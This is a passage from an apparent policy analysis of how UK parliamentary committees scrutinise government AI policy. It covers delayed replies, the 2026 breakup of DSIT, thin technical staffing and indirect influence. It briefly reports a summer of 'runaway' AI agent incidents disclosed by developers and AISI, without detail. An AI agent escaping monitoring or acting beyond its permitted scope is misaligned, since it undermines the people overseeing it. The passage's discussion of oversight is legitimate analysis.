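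The government was also late in replying to other AI reports, though by much less. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee says the reply to its interim report came out on 16 November 2023, after 77 days. The human rights committee waited 67 days in 2026, despite a change of prime minister shortly before it reported. So a delay of one or two weeks seems normal. If the new government had started its two months on 5 July and been two weeks late, it would have replied in the third week of September. The election can explain the delay until then, but not the nearly four months that followed.

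### How scrutiny loses its thread

An election removes the people who remember what a committee asked for. A new committee can take up an old inquiry but has no duty to, and new members usually want to choose their own subjects. Onwurah's question to Narayan about the 2023 request is an exception that depended on one chair's persistence.

A government can abolish a department without an election. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had run the Bletchley summit, existed for less than three and a half years before Burnham broke it up in July 2026. Its work went to the business department, the culture department and the Cabinet Office. Markson (2026) reports in *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* that Onwurah wrote to all three asking which teams were going where, and wanted an answer by 21 August. The three secretaries of state sent a joint letter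 about the changes on 8 September, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

The Commons science committee continued after the reorganisation but no longer had a department to scrutinise. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) describes changes to the Commons' standing orders that MPs were due to agree on 14 September. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee became the Science and Technology Committee, and its official remit covered only the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser. The Business and Trade Committee took on the enlarged business department and added "Innovation, Science" to its name. Onwurah had written to Narayan about voluntary commitments ten days before the changes, asking him to reply by 18 September, four days after them.

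The narrower remit does not stop the committee from studying AI. According to the Hansard Society, the Commons made a very similar change in 2009, when it converted a committee on innovation and universities into one that scrutinised the Government Office for Science. The resulting committee opened the AI inquiry in October 2022, before DSIT existed. But the science committee lacks a large department whose ministers expect to answer to it regularly. The business committee now has the stronger claim on ministers, and has used it, but its members are not obliged to pursue the questions that the science committee left open.

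Ministers also lost a place to settle these questions when Burnham cut the number of Cabinet committees from twelve to seven and abolished the one for digital and technology policy. Research Agenda notes that no Cabinet committee now has a specific brief for science or technology. This could make it harder to carry out a review that needs every department's help.

Onwurah accepted that spreading technology policy across government had merit, but warned that reorganising would take time and resources away from policy work. Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* cites her committee's finding that the earlier move of the Government Digital Service into DSIT, in July 2024, had caused operational delays.

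Witnesses also leave their posts. Clifford left government two days after he gave evidence on Bletchley, and Donelan lost her seat at the election. Kyle and Kendall followed her as secretaries of state at DSIT before it closed. Officials tend to stay longer. Alexandra Jones sat beside Kyle at the Lords hearing in November 2024 as a director-general at DSIT, and answered MPs' questions in October 2026 for the business department. A committee following up an old promise may learn more from an official like Jones than from the latest minister. Narayan is an exception among ministers, having held the AI portfolio since September 2025, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights thought this continuity would help keep its evidence relevant.

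A shortage of technical staff makes all of this worse. Select committees have small teams, and few people who understand frontier models want to join them when AI companies pay far more. The human rights committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions with the help of one special adviser, Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at Birmingham. Such an adviser can greatly improve a report but usually leaves when the inquiry ends, so nobody is left to judge whether the technical claims the government makes a year later are true.

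Committees therefore depend on the companies for much of what they know. Google, Microsoft and Meta all gave evidence to the human rights inquiry. When Narayan told Parliament about that summer's runaway agents in a written statement on 7 September, he relied on incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had themselves reported. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) said that good security and monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". A committee without its own experts can hardly test that claim, and it cannot simply borrow experts from AISI, because one of the incidents was AISI's own.

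As a partial solution, the Commons Health and Social Care Committee proposed in 2020 a panel of independent experts to judge the government's progress on its own promises. The panel published its first evaluation, on maternity services, the following year, and graded the government much as inspectors grade hospitals. A similar panel on AI could keep its members when a minister or department changed, and could reassess the same promises every year. Its members would need to have no financial ties to AI developers, which would rule out many of the best-qualified candidates.

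### Publicity and anticipation

People who work with committees often object that counting recommendations misses most of what committees do. Russell and Benton agreed that committees have influence in other ways and identified seven, including drawing evidence together, changing ministers' priorities, exposing mistakes and "generating fear". A minister who expects a difficult hearing may drop a bad idea or speed up a late decision beforehand. The committee then doesn't need to make a recommendation, so its success doesn't appear in a table like the one above.

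Some evidence from inside government supports this. An official told Russell and another colleague, Daniel Gover, that ministers see a committee's report as the work of "a bunch of serious people" and not just one maverick MP. Committees have also become better known. The Home Affairs Committee's press mentions rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, according to Civil Service World's *the increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees*, and mentions of all committees together rose to between two and a half and three times their earlier level in four years. These figures measure attention, though, and a minister can get a lot of bad publicity without changing a policy.

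Publicity can also make a committee's findings sound firmer than they are. In May 2024 the science committee had only heard suggestions that AISI could not get access to some models, but Rowe's *MPs on AI* stated as fact that the institute "has been unable to access some developers' models". This put more pressure on the companies, but a developer that had cooperated fully could have complained of unfair treatment.

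The chatbot powers are the best AI example of Parliament influencing the government other than through a formal recommendation. Narayan told the human rights committee that the government had noticed the gap "not least through conversations across Parliament", and that bereaved parents' testimony had helped persuade ministers to move fast. Parliamentary pressure seems to have contributed to a change in the law, although it would be hard to credit any one report or hearing.

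His September statement is weaker evidence that scrutiny changed anything. It appeared three days after Onwurah wrote to ask for the government's assessment of the OpenAI incident, and it included one. It also mentioned £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and one to build a government team to respond to incidents with AI agents. But the programmes came from an existing defence plan, and the summer's incidents gave ministers ample reason to make a statement even without Onwurah's letter. Ministers still did not say what developers had to report.

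The argument that governments make better decisions because they anticipate scrutiny is hard to disprove, because a supporter can credit any good decision to fear of a committee and blame any bad one on something else. For better evidence, members can write down the government's policy when they announce a hearing and check whether it changes before the minister appears. They can ask former officials whether the hearing came up when ministers were deciding. They can also compare two similar promises, one that a committee was pursuing and one that nobody was. If the government kept both equally well, the committee probably made little difference.
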